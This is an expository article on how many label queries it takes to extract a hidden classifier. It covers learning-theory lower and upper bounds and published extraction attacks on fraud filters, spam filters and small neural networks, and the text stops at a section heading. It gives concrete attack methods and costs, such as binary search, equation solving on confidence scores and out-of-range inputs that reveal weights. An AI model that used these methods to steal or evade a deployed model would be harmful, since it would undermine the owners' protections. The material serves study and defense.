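# How many label queries it takes to steal a classifier: what learning theory proves and what attacks do

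## What does it mean to steal a classifier by asking only for labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's fraud filter, for example, accepts or rejects payments. Owners often keep the classifier secret and only let outsiders send it inputs and receive answers. Model extraction, or model stealing, means using those answers to build a copy of the classifier without seeing its parameters or training data. In the most restricted case, called label-only or hard-label access, each answer gives the predicted class and no scores, so the fraud filter might return only the word "reject".

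Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, list several reasons to copy a classifier, including avoiding per-query fees, exposing private training data, and finding inputs that evade a filter. They extracted models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, and pointed out that a service that returns only labels puts the attacker in a setting learning theorists already knew well. Much of the vocabulary for that setting comes from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), which studies the kinds of question a learner might ask a teacher. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used such questions to recover a linear spam filter's weights so that they could find the message that would get through with the least change.

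### The attacker, the queries and the copy

The attacker wants to copy a hidden classifier f* and knows a hypothesis class F, a set of classifiers that contains f*. F might be all linear classifiers on 20 features, or all decision trees with at most 50 leaves. The attacker picks an input x, receives the label f*(x), and uses all the answers so far to pick the next input. A request for the target's label on an input the learner chooses is called a membership query, because Angluin pictured the target as a set, where the learner submits an element and is told whether it is a member. With two classes, each answer is one bit.

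In 2016 attackers often knew F, because services documented the type of model they trained. When the documentation didn't give the type, Tramèr and colleagues ran an attack for each plausible type and kept whichever copy matched the target on test inputs. An attacker can reuse the same recorded answers for several guesses.

The source of the inputs matters a good deal. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe three settings that give the learner increasing power. A passive learner gets labels for inputs drawn at random from some distribution. A pool-based learner has a fixed set of sampled, unlabeled inputs and chooses which to have labeled. Under query synthesis, the learner may make up any point in the input space, including points that no data source would ever produce. Synthesis is awkward when a human provides the labels.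 Angluin worried about a learning system that would have to generate simulated X-rays of tumors for a doctor to classify. A deployed classifier avoids this problem because it will usually label meaningless inputs as well as real ones.

A "copy" can also mean several things. Agreement is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the copy and the target give the same label, and the error ε is one minus agreement. The choice of distribution can change the figure. Tramèr and colleagues measured error both on held-out data and on points scattered evenly over the input space. In their label-only attacks on models with more than two classes, the copies had lower error on the held-out data, probably because real inputs tended to lie far from where the label changes. Functional equivalence is stricter and requires the same label on every input, or on all but a negligible share.

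A copy can meet either goal and still be wrong about the underlying task. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes fidelity, meaning agreement with the target, from accuracy on the task. For example, a faithful copy of a flawed spam filter lets the same spam through. A functionally equivalent copy can also have different parameters from the original. In a common type of neural network, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all the weights leading out of it leaves every output unchanged. Queries can't distinguish the two versions, so an attacker can at most identify a family of networks that behave alike.

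The theory bounds query complexity, the number of queries needed in the worst case over the class F, regardless of computing time. A strategy that needs few queries can still be infeasible to run. For example, Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy for a different and stronger kind of query, in which the learner submits a whole hypothesis and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. Each counterexample rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so a class of 2^100 hypotheses takes about 100 queries. But a learner who runs the strategy directly has to keep a list of all 2^100 hypotheses.

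### A threshold on a line

In the standard first example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier in the class has a single cutoff θ, giving label 1 to inputs above it and label 0 to inputs at or below it. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, presents this as a fraud filter that scores every payment on one risk feature and accepts those below a secret threshold. If inputs are spread evenly over the interval, a copy with cutoff θ′ disagrees with the target on a share |θ′ − θ| of inputs, so an error of at most ε = 0.001 requires finding the cutoff to within a thousandth.

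A passive learner sees the labels of m random inputs and places the copy's cutoff at the smallest input with label 1. The copy misses the goal exactly when none of the inputs lands in the stretch of length 0.001 just above θ, which happens with probability (1 − 0.001)^m. (If θ lies within 0.001 of the right end, the copy always meets the goal.) With 1,000 labels the probability of failure is about 37 percent, and reducing it to 5 percent takes about 3,000. In general, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

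An attacker with membership queries first queries 0.5. If the label is 1, the cutoff θ lies below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; if the label is 0, the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains θ, so its length after k queries is 2^−k. After ten queries the length is 1/1,024, so any point in the interval gives an error below 1/1,000. In general, an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up. For an error of one in a million, binary search needs 20 labels and the passive learner needs about three million.

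The attacker saves queries by choosing each input after seeing the previous answers. An attacker who could choose any inputs but had to fix them all in advance would need an evenly spaced grid of several hundred points to reach the same precision.

The attack also relies on the inputs being evenly spread. Suppose that all real payments score between 0.3995 and 0.4003 and that the bank's cutoff falls among them. Ten halvings of the unit interval narrow the cutoff to a range from about 0.3994 to 0.4004, which still contains every real payment, so a copy with its cutoff in the wrong part of that range could be wrong about nearly all of them. Wang and Dughmi show that whatever points a learner queries, if it neither knows the distribution nor can sample from it, the distribution may lie entirely away from those points. Here the attacker can avoid the problem by collecting 3,000 unlabeled payments,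 sorting them by score and running the binary search over the sorted list, which takes 12 labels. For thresholds, then, a pool of unlabeled inputs works as well as the freedom to make up inputs, but Wang and Dughmi show that this is no longer true for linear classifiers on as few as two features.

### From learner to attacker

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, turned extraction into a formal experiment. Its fixed ingredients are a hypothesis class F, a way of measuring error, a tolerance ε and a budget of q queries. A server holds some f* from F. The attacker gets a description of F, sends at most q inputs one after another, receives f*(x) for each, and finally outputs a candidate copy f̂. The experiment has outcome 1 if the error of f̂ is at most ε, and outcome 0 otherwise. An attacker carries out an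 *ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ against F* if

Pr[outcome 1] ≥ γ for every f* in F,

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices. The phrase to watch is "for every f* in F". The definition concerns an attack on a whole class, and there is no averaging over the models that people are likely to deploy. In these terms the binary search above is a 0.001-extraction attack of complexity 10 and confidence 1 against thresholds.

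Learning theory defines a successful query-synthesis learner in nearly the same words. After q(ε, δ) queries, the learner must output a hypothesis that has error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever f* in F its oracle uses. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any such learner gives an ε-extraction attack of complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ, because the attacker can run the learner and pass its queries to the server. The server replies as the oracle would have, so the learner's guarantee carries over. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose query synthesis rather than versions of active learning that draw inputs from the data distribution, because an attacker may know nothing about that distribution and need not draw queries from it.

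This is little more than a renaming, but it is useful because algorithms that theorists designed for cooperative teachers can be used unchanged as attacks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues went on to test attacks from active learning on linear classifiers, kernel machines and decision trees. Conversely, an attacker who can win the experiment against every f* in F has, by definition, a query-synthesis learner for F. A proof that every such learner needs at least q queries therefore also proves that the attacker needs at least q.

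For the owner of a particular model the two kinds of bound have quite different force. An upper bound comes with an algorithm, and the algorithm works against every member of the class. If the owner's model belongs to F, the interface accepts arbitrary inputs and the labels are truthful, then the model falls within the stated number of queries, and the owner has no grounds for hoping to be an exception. (The computing time may still be out of reach.)

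A lower bound gives the owner much less, because it establishes only that some member of the class is hard to copy, and the owner's model may be one of the easy ones. Take classifiers that give label 1 inside an interval [a, b] and 0 outside it, again with evenly spread inputs and ε = 0.001. If the hidden interval is [0.2, 0.8], a query at 0.5 lands inside it, and two binary searches find the ends with about 20 more labels. If the hidden interval is only 0.002 wide, the attacker must first find a point inside it, and it could be in any of 500 non-overlapping positions. In the worst case that takes about 500 queries, nearly all of them answered 0. The class has a high query complexity because of its narrow intervals, so that figure doesn't show that a wide interval is hard to copy.

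Which classifiers are hard to steal depends on the attacker's goal. An interval 0.0005 wide is even harder to find, but an attacker who tolerates an error of 0.001 does not need to find it, because a copy that answers 0 everywhere agrees with the target on 99.95 percent of inputs and requires no queries. Only an attacker who wants functional equivalence has to find the interval, so a lower bound on the queries needed for functional equivalence does not apply to an attacker who accepts 99.9 percent agreement.

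### When the answer holds more than a label

Bounds also depend on what the interface returns, and the clearest contrast is with numeric outputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use linear regression, where the model computes

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

and returns the number itself. Each answer is a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown coefficients. With two features, a query at (0, 0) returns a₀, a query at (1, 0) returns a₀ + a₁, and a query at (0, 1) returns a₀ + a₂; three answers and two subtractions give the whole model. In general, d + 1 queries suffice as long as the equations are linearly independent. The attack is exact, needs no adaptivity, and in the terms of the experiment has ε = 0 and confidence 1.

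The same trick works on a real classifier if the interface reports confidence. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, computes w·x + β and uses a fixed S-shaped function to convert the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An attacker who sees the probability can invert the function to get a linear equation in w and β. Tramèr and colleagues prove that d + 1 answers are both necessary and sufficient for recovering w and β. On their test models this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input they tried. When they hid the probabilities and used the line-search method of Lowd and Meek on the labels, the average rose about 50-fold, to about 2,050 queries. At the $0.0001 that Amazon then charged per prediction, that many queries would cost about 20 cents. Multiplying w and β by the same positive number changes the probabilities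 but none of the labels, so a label-only attacker can find the boundary but not how confident the model is on either side of it.

Equation solving can also copy small neural networks, but with weaker guarantees, because the equations are no longer linear and a numerical solver can converge to a wrong solution. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 2,225 unknown parameters and one hidden layer of 20 neurons. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, their copy agreed with the network on 99.96 percent of test inputs.

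Some interfaces return explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, such as a bank might offer a rejected applicant. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear classifier's boundary exactly. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the line from the input to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the direction of w. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so it fixes the offset. If the bank measures change another way, such as by adding up the absolute changes in each feature, their bound rises to one more query than the number of features.

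Even a refusal to answer can be informative. Gaikwad lets the fraud filter reply "review needed" on 30 percent of payments and compares two ways of choosing which. If the filter abstains at random, the attacker in the threshold example gets no label for three queries in ten and needs about 14 queries instead of 10. If it abstains on the payments closest to the cutoff θ, which are those within 0.15 of it when inputs are evenly spread, an attacker who knows the rule still needs only about ten queries. This attacker never sees a label near θ, but can binary-search for the score at which "accept" changes to "review needed" and add 0.15. For richer classes and the input distributions least favorable to the attacker, Gaikwad proves that abstaining near the boundary protects much less against theft than abstaining at random, because the number of queries needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

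## How many label queries does counting alone require?

The simplest lower bound on label queries compares the number of classifiers the target might be with the number of answer sequences the attacker might receive. If there are more classifiers than sequences, at least two classifiers produce the same sequence, and the attacker can't tell them apart.

### Counting transcripts

Suppose the interface returns one of K labels for each query, and consider first an attacker who makes q queries and no random choices. The first query is always the same. The second depends only on the first answer, so there are at most K possible second queries, and likewise at most K² possible third queries. The attack forms a tree with K branches at every query and at most K^q endpoints. Each endpoint corresponds to one transcript, the full list of answers, after which the attacker outputs one copy.

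Now suppose the hypothesis class contains N classifiers, no two of which give the same label on every input. An attacker who can identify any of them must reach a different endpoint for each one. So K^q has to be at least N, which means

q ≥ log N / log K.

To tell a million classifiers apart, an attacker needs at least 20 queries if there are two labels and at least six if there are ten. This holds however cleverly the attacker picks the queries and however much computing time is available.

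For some classes, the counting bound is close to the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a spam filter has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and rejects any message containing at least five words from a secret list of ten. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible lists, so an attacker needs at least 78 queries. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) gives a method for classes of this kind. The attacker puts the vocabulary in a fixed order and queries messages made of the first j words. A binary search over j finds the word at which the label changes to "reject", which must be the fifth secret word in the order. The words before it include exactly four secret words, so a message made of them is one secret word short of rejection. The attacker can add any group of later words to that message and learn from a single query whether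 the group contains a secret word. A similar test on the earlier part of the vocabulary removes words instead of adding them. With an efficient way of choosing the groups, the whole attack takes at most about 107 queries.

### Copies that are only nearly right

Most attackers will accept a copy with a small error, and for many classes an exact copy is impossible. For example, a threshold classifier's cutoff can be any real number between 0 and 1, so N is infinite and no finite number of labels can identify the cutoff exactly. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993) obtained a bound for approximate copies by counting only classifiers that are far apart.

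For a given input distribution and tolerance ε, let M be the packing number of the class at distance 2ε, which is the largest number of classifiers in the class that pairwise disagree on more than a share 2ε of inputs. No copy can be within ε of two of these classifiers, because those two would then disagree on at most 2ε of inputs. Each endpoint of the attacker's tree therefore yields a good enough copy of at most one of the M classifiers, so K^q must be at least M.

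Random choices help the attacker very little. Krivcenko and colleagues give a short proof for two labels, which works equally well for K:

1. Pick the target uniformly at random from the M classifiers.
2. Fix the outcomes of the attacker's coin flips. What remains is an ordinary tree with at most K^q endpoints, so it succeeds on at most K^q of the M targets. Its chance of success is at most K^q / M.
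3. Average over the coin flips. Since the limit in step 2 applies to every outcome of the flips, it also applies to the average.
4. An attacker who succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on every target also does so on a random one, so 1 − δ ≤ K^q / M.

Rearranging gives

q ≥ log((1 − δ)M) / log K.

The bound holds even if the copy is outside the class, so an attacker can't lower it by imitating a linear classifier with a neural network, for example. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that tolerating failure also reduces the bound very little. With two labels, accepting failure half the time lowers it by one query, and accepting success only once in a thousand tries lowers it by about ten.

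For thresholds with evenly spread inputs and ε = 0.001, there is room for 500 cutoffs slightly more than 0.002 apart, so the bound is nine queries. Binary search meets this bound, because after nine halvings the remaining interval has length 1/512, and a copy with its cutoff at the midpoint has an error below 0.001.

Kulkarni and colleagues proved their bound for a learner who may ask any yes/no question about the target. They also proved a nearly matching upper bound for that learner, who can list enough classifiers that one of them must be within ε of the target, then ask which half of the list that classifier is in, then which quarter, and so on. Only the lower bound carries over to an attacker with label-only access, because membership queries are yes/no questions but most yes/no questions about a classifier aren't membership queries. For example, the narrow interval takes about 500 membership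 queries to find, but a learner who may ask questions like "Is it in the left half?" needs only nine.

### Linear classifiers

The packing bound gives a useful figure for homogeneous halfspaces, the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Each one labels an input x with the sign of w·x, where w is a direction in d-dimensional space. If inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction from the origin, two halfspaces whose directions differ by an angle θ disagree on a share θ/π of inputs. This is because inputs projected onto the plane containing the two directions are spread evenly over all angles, and the classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges, each with angle θ out of the full 2π. For example, classifiers whose directions are 1.8 degrees apart disagree on 1 percent of inputs.

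The packing number is therefore the number of directions one can choose with every pair more than 2πε apart. Keep adding directions until there is no room for another. Every possible direction now lies within an angle 2πε of a chosen one, so caps of that radius around the chosen directions cover the whole sphere. For ε below 1/4, each cap covers at most a share ½(2πε)^(d−1) of the sphere, so there must be at least 2/(2πε)^(d−1) of them. For two labels and an attacker who succeeds at least half the time, the bound becomes

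q ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/(2πε)).

With 20 features, this bound is 76 queries for an error of 1 percent and 139 for an error of 0.1 percent. With 784 features, it is about 3,100 queries for an error of 1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in error adds about 3.3 queries per dimension. Theorists summarize the bound as order d·log(1/ε). It also applies to linear classifiers in general, since they include the homogeneous ones.

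Specifying a halfspace to within ε takes about d·log(1/ε) bits, and a two-way label supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least about d·log(1/ε) queries (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*). The paper also cites algorithms that match this bound for homogeneous halfspaces, up to a constant factor. A passive learner needs on the order of d/ε labels, because most random inputs fall far from the boundary and have labels the learner could have predicted.

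The counting argument depends on each query returning one label. Krivcenko and colleagues show that a quantum computer that can submit many inputs in superposition can learn a halfspace with a number of queries that grows only as log(d/ε). This attack needs an interface that accepts quantum states, and ordinary prediction services do not have one.

### A network with 13,546 parameters

Counting also gives a minimum number of label queries for neural networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) copies small image classifiers from their labels alone. One has 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image), four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and ten classes. It is a ReLU network, meaning each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (the bias), then outputs the result if positive and zero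 otherwise.

The first hidden layer has 784 × 16 + 16 = 12,560 parameters, counting weights and biases. Each of the next three layers has 16 × 16 + 16 = 272, and the output layer has 16 × 10 + 10 = 170, for a total of 13,546. If the owner stores each parameter in 32 bits, the network takes 433,472 bits, so there are at most 2^433,472 possible settings. A ten-way answer supplies at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Dividing 433,472 by 3.32 gives about 130,000 answers.

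Counting alone cannot prove that an attacker who knows the architecture needs more than about 130,000 queries, and it does not prove that stealing the network takes that many. N in the bound is the number of distinct classifiers, but 2^433,472 counts parameter settings, many of which compute the same classifier. Counting only distinct classifiers would give a lower figure. The true requirement could still exceed the counting bound for other reasons, as it does for the narrow intervals. The figure also doesn't predict how many queries the attack of Ito and colleagues uses.

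Some of the duplication is easy to count:

- Reordering the 16 neurons within a layer changes nothing, and doing this in all four layers accounts for about 177 bits, or 53 queries.
- Each of the 64 hidden neurons can be rescaled, as in the earlier example of doubling the weights in and halving the weights out.
- The label depends only on which of the ten output scores, called logits, is largest. As Ito and colleagues note, adding the same function to every logit or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

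Ignoring rounding, the rescalings and the freedom in the logits make 82 of the 13,546 parameters redundant. Together with the reorderings, they lower the ceiling by less than 1 percent. Other duplicates are harder to count. For example, if a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative weights and a negative bias, it outputs zero on every input, because the neurons feeding it never output a negative number. Any negative values of its 17 incoming parameters and any values of its 16 outgoing weights then give the same classifier.

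Tolerating some error further lowers the number of queries required. Ito and colleagues report copies that agree with their targets on more than 98 percent of random Gaussian inputs. For an attacker satisfied with 98 percent agreement, the relevant count is the size of the largest set of networks in which every two disagree on more than 4 percent of inputs.

The attacker's prior knowledge can matter far more than any of this. If the attacker knows the owner rounded every weight to 8 bits, the ceiling drops to about 33,000. If the attacker has the training data and the exact training code, and lacks only the owner's 32-bit random seed, there are about 4.3 billion candidates. Counting then requires only ten answers, but comparing all the candidates would mean training 4.3 billion networks.

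Usually the attacker's knowledge is vaguer, and some targets are more likely than others. The tree argument then shows that after q answers, the attacker's chance of identifying the target exactly is at most the combined probability of the K^q most likely classifiers. If a few thousand classifiers account for most of the probability, a small number of answers may be enough to identify the target most of the time, even though the worst case over the whole class requires many.

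### Knowing where the inputs fall

The packing number depends on the input distribution, and the bound holds even if the attacker knows that distribution. Wang and Dughmi showed, in an argument about membership queries, that an attacker who neither knows the distribution nor can sample from it is much worse off. Kulkarni and colleagues had already proved the stronger result that even a learner who may ask any yes/no question, including questions about the distribution, can guarantee a small error only if the hypothesis class is finite.

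The proof starts from any finite list of classifiers in an infinite class. The class always contains another classifier that gives different labels to some pair of inputs, while each classifier on the list gives both inputs the same label. If the distribution puts half its weight on each of these inputs, the new classifier disagrees with every classifier on the list half the time. Repeating this step produces an infinite sequence of classifiers, each with its own distribution. Whatever yes-or-no question the learner asks, at least one answer is consistent with infinitely many classifiers in the sequence, and an adversary can always give that answer.

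Every classifier stored on a computer belongs to a finite class because its parameters have finite precision, so the result doesn't make extraction impossible in practice. But an attacker who relies on finiteness has to identify the target exactly, and the number of queries this takes depends on the size of the class, not on ε.

Random samples solve the problem by showing the attacker where inputs fall. Eisenberg and Rivest (1990) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples* that a learner that doesn't know the distribution needs on the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random examples, even if it can also choose its own examples. The bound holds for any class in which every classifier has others arbitrarily close to it, such as thresholds or halfspaces. It seems at first to contradict what binary search achieves.

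*On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992) gives the full proof. Given a learner, a target classifier and a distribution, an adversary picks a second classifier so close to the target that the learner will almost certainly never see an input on which the two differ. The adversary then moves a share ε of the probability onto one input where they differ. Until a random draw lands on this input, the learner can't tell which of the two classifiers is the target, and if it guesses wrong, its error is at least ε. The chance that m draws all miss this input is (1 − ε)^m, so the learner needs enough draws to make that chance small.

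There is no contradiction, because the theorem sets a minimum on the number of inputs the learner must draw, not on the number of labels it must request. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires just over 2,900 draws. The attacker who collected 3,000 unlabeled payments and then ran a binary search over them meets this requirement but sends the bank's interface only 12 queries. An attacker with a ready source of realistic inputs may need almost no effort or money to make the draws.

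An attacker who has partial knowledge of the distribution can do without samples. Eisenberg shows that log₂(s/ε) queries are enough for a threshold if the attacker knows that the probability of any stretch of the line is at most s times its length. Suppose real payments are spread evenly between scores of 0.3995 and 0.4003, the case in which ten halvings of the whole line were not enough. Then s is 1,250, and an attacker who knows this figure, but not where the payments lie, needs 21 queries and no samples.

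## Why can a very simple classifier need exponentially many queries?

The counting bound is close to the true number of queries only if the attacker can keep finding inputs that about half of the remaining candidates accept. Some simple classifiers have no such inputs, so the attacker has to rule out candidates almost one at a time. The narrow intervals needed about 500 queries, while the counting bound was nine. The gap can be far larger for linear classifiers on yes/no features.

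### One accepted string in a billion

Suppose each input is a string of n bits, and the hidden classifier accepts only one of the 2ⁿ possible strings, z, as a password check does. This classifier is a halfspace, because it can be written as a weighted sum of the bits with a cutoff. The weight at each position is +1 if z has a 1 there and −1 if z has a 0, and an input is accepted if its sum is at least the number of ones in z. For z = 101, the weights are +1, −1 and +1, and the cutoff is 2. The string 101 scores exactly 2. Each position where another string differs from z lowers the score by 1, so no other string reaches the cutoff.

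In the worst case, the oracle answers "no" to every query for as long as it can. Each "no" rules out only the string the attacker just tried, so after 2^n − 2 different queries, two strings are left and the attacker can't tell which is z. The attacker needs one more query, for a total of 2^n − 1, which is 1,073,741,823 for n = 30. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, those queries would cost about $107,000.

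Counting gives a lower bound of only 30 queries for this class, because there are 2^30 needles. Even for the class of all halfspaces on n bits, which has at most 2^(n²) members, the bound is at most n², or 900. An answer supplies a full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If every string is equally likely to be z, the first answer is almost certain to be "no" and supplies about 0.00000003 bits on average. At that rate, collecting 30 bits takes about a billion queries.

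Random guessing helps little. An attacker who tries a million strings in random order has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding z, and needs about 537 million queries for a 50% chance.

The number of queries a classifier needs has little to do with how complicated it is. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) surveys results for many classes of classifier on bits, including parity. A parity classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of the features in some secret group are on. The class also includes the reverse of each such rule. Changing any feature in the group flips the label, so parity looks erratic. Yet an attacker can identify the classifier exactly with n + 1 queries, where n is the number of features: one query with every feature off, and one with each feature on by itself. By a counting argument, no attacker can do better.

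For linear classifiers, the number of queries depends heavily on which weights are possible. If every weight is 0 or 1, as in the spam filter with a secret list of ten words, Bshouty cites an algorithm that needs only on the order of n queries. With whole-number weights up to k, the number grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k. With weights of −1, 0 or 1, the lower bound is on the order of 2^n/√n, so querying every possible input is close to the best strategy. Without negative weights, adding words can never make the filter accept a message it would otherwise reject. An attacker can therefore start from a message containing the whole vocabulary, which the filter must reject if it rejects anything. With negative weights, the attacker may not know how to find even one message with the rarer label.

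### Three ways around the needle

If inputs are evenly spread over all 2^n strings, an attacker who tolerates an error rate of one in a billion needs no queries, because a copy that rejects everything is wrong only about z. The packing bound is also zero once ε is at least 2^−n, because two needles disagree on only two strings and so are never more than 2ε apart. Whether such a copy is useful depends on which inputs occur in practice. People who use a password check mostly type the right password, so a copy that rejects everything would disagree with the real check most of the time.

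An attacker who already has an accepted input can also avoid the search. For a needle, that input is z itself, so there is nothing left to find, but an accepted input also helps with less extreme classifiers. Suppose a bank looks at 30 yes/no fields and accepts an application only if ten particular fields have particular values. An attacker who knows which ten fields matter but has no accepted application still has to find a needle on ten bits, which takes up to 1,023 queries. An attacker with one accepted application needs only 30 queries, even without knowing which fields matter. Each query changes a single field of the accepted application, and the label changes exactly when that field is one of the ten.

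A learner who could submit a whole hypothesis and receive a counterexample, as in Angluin's majority-vote strategy, would get an accepted input immediately. At most one needle accepts any given string, so the majority vote rejects everything, and the only counterexample is z. Prediction services don't answer that kind of query, but a leaked or observed input can give an attacker the same information.

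A halfspace on bits can be hard to copy even when the attacker has examples of both labels. Suppose a classifier accepts every string whose first bit is 1, plus one secret string whose first bit is 0. For n = 30, this is a halfspace with needle weights on the last 29 bits and a weight of 29 on the first. It accepts just over half of all strings, so the attacker can easily find examples of both labels, but finding the secret string still takes about 537 million queries in the worst case.

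Finally, the attacker can avoid the exponential search by sending numbers other than 0 and 1, if the server computes the weighted sum for whatever numbers it receives. The attacker sends an input with 31 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so the sum is +31 if the weight on position i is +1 and −31 if it is −1. The cutoff is the number of ones in z, which is between 0 and 30, so the server accepts the input in the first case and rejects it in the second. Thirty such queries, one for each position, reveal the sign of every weight and therefore all of z.

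With three bits and z = 101, the attacker can query (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The sums are 4, −4 and 4, and the cutoff is 2, so the answers are "yes", "no" and "yes". The method also works if the weights have different sizes. For a halfspace that computes w·x + t, a query with the value M in position i and zeros elsewhere reveals the sign of wᵢ if M is larger than |t|/|wᵢ|. In the example with a secret exception, 29 such queries reveal the exception.

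So stealing the same linear rule can take a billion queries or 30, depending on whether the interface accepts values other than 0 and 1 in yes/no fields. The owner can block the 30-query attack by checking that every field contains 0 or 1.

### Teaching and specifying

Learning theorists' general method for finding obstacles like the needle starts by comparing the attacker with a teacher who knows the target. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1991) defines the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of labeled inputs a teacher must reveal to single out the hardest-to-teach target from the rest of the class. For thresholds on a grid of points, the teaching dimension is 2, because the teacher can reveal the two neighboring points where the label changes.

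An attacker needs at least as many queries as the teaching dimension. Once the attacker has identified a target, the queries and their answers have ruled out every other classifier in the class, so a teacher could have used the same labeled examples to teach that target.

However, this lower bound is almost useless for needles. Their teaching dimension is 1, because a teacher only has to show the accepted string. Adding the classifier that rejects everything to the class raises the attacker's worst case by only one query, but it raises the teaching dimension to 2^n, because the teacher must show that classifier's label on every string to rule out all the needles.

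Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, addressed this with a quantity now called the *extended teaching dimension*, or ETD. For any labeling h of the inputs, whether or not h belongs to the class, a specifying set is a set of inputs such that at most one member of the class agrees with h on all of them. Each h has a smallest specifying set size, and the ETD is the maximum of these sizes over all h. For needles, the maximum occurs when h rejects every string, and specifying that h takes 2^n − 1 strings.

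The ETD is a lower bound on queries for the same reason that the attacker fails against the always-"no" oracle. If the oracle answers every query according to the worst h, at least two members of the class fit all the answers until the queries include a specifying set for h. Until then, the attacker can't know which one is the target.

For thresholds, the ETD is still 2. Any labeling of the grid that is not a threshold gives label 1 to some point and label 0 to a point farther right, and no threshold agrees with both labels.

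For some classes, the ordinary teaching dimension is enough to determine whether they can be learned from membership queries. According to *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension*, Hellerstein and colleagues (1996) proved this for classes closed under projection, meaning that fixing any feature at 0 or 1 always produces another classifier in the class. Needles don't meet this condition, because fixing a bit at the wrong value produces a classifier that rejects everything. Halfspaces on bits do meet it, and their teaching dimension is 2^n.

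### The halving algorithm

The ETD also leads to an attack. The *halving algorithm* keeps track of the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with every answer so far, and repeats these steps:

1. For each input, take a majority vote of the version space. Together, the votes define a labeling h, which may not belong to the class.
2. Find a smallest specifying set for h and query its members one at a time.
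3. If an answer disagrees with h, at least half of the version space is wrong about that input. Discard those classifiers and start again.
4. If every answer agrees with h, at most one classifier is left, and it must be the target.

Each round takes at most ETD queries, and a class of N classifiers allows at most log₂ N rounds, so the total is at most ETD × log₂ N. For thresholds with 1,024 possible cutoffs, the bound is 20 queries, while binary search uses 10.

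Bshouty describes a better version that looks for a reasonably even split before using a specifying set. If some input divides the version space so that the smaller part has at least a share α of the classifiers, the attacker queries that input. Otherwise, the attacker queries a specifying set for the majority vote, and any disagreement leaves at most a share α of the version space. In this way, the attacker makes the expensive queries only when a disagreement would rule out nearly everything. With α at about log₂(ETD)/ETD, the bounds on the number of queries Q that the best strategy needs are

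max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ Q ≤ (ETD / log₂ ETD) · log₂ N + ETD.

For a class of a million classifiers with an ETD of 1,000, the simple halving algorithm takes up to about 20,000 queries and the better version up to about 3,000, while the lower bound is 1,000. For the 30-bit needles, the lower bound is 2^30 − 1 queries and the upper bound is about twice that.

*On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Makhoul, 2018) credits these bounds to Moshkov and notes that Moshkov also found classes that need as many queries as the upper bound, up to a constant factor. So no general formula based only on ETD and N can improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

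These bounds ignore computing time. Finding a smallest specifying set is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. A simpler strategy is to query whichever input splits the version space most evenly. Bshouty and Makhoul report that this never uses more than ln N times the smallest possible number of queries, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. They also prove that the strategy is within a factor of about 0.69 × (ETD + 1) of the best, which is a stronger guarantee when the ETD is small. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of classifiers and inputs, and halfspaces on 30 bits are too numerous even to list.

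Bshouty and Makhoul also examine the usual way of proving lower bounds. An adversary picks a group of B candidates such that every query has some answer that removes at most r of them, so the attacker needs at least (B − 1)/r queries. For needles, r is 1, which again gives 2^n − 1. They prove that the best bound of this kind exceeds the ETD by at most one, so finding the worst labeling h gives nearly as strong a bound as finding the worst group of candidates.

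### Intervals and the star number

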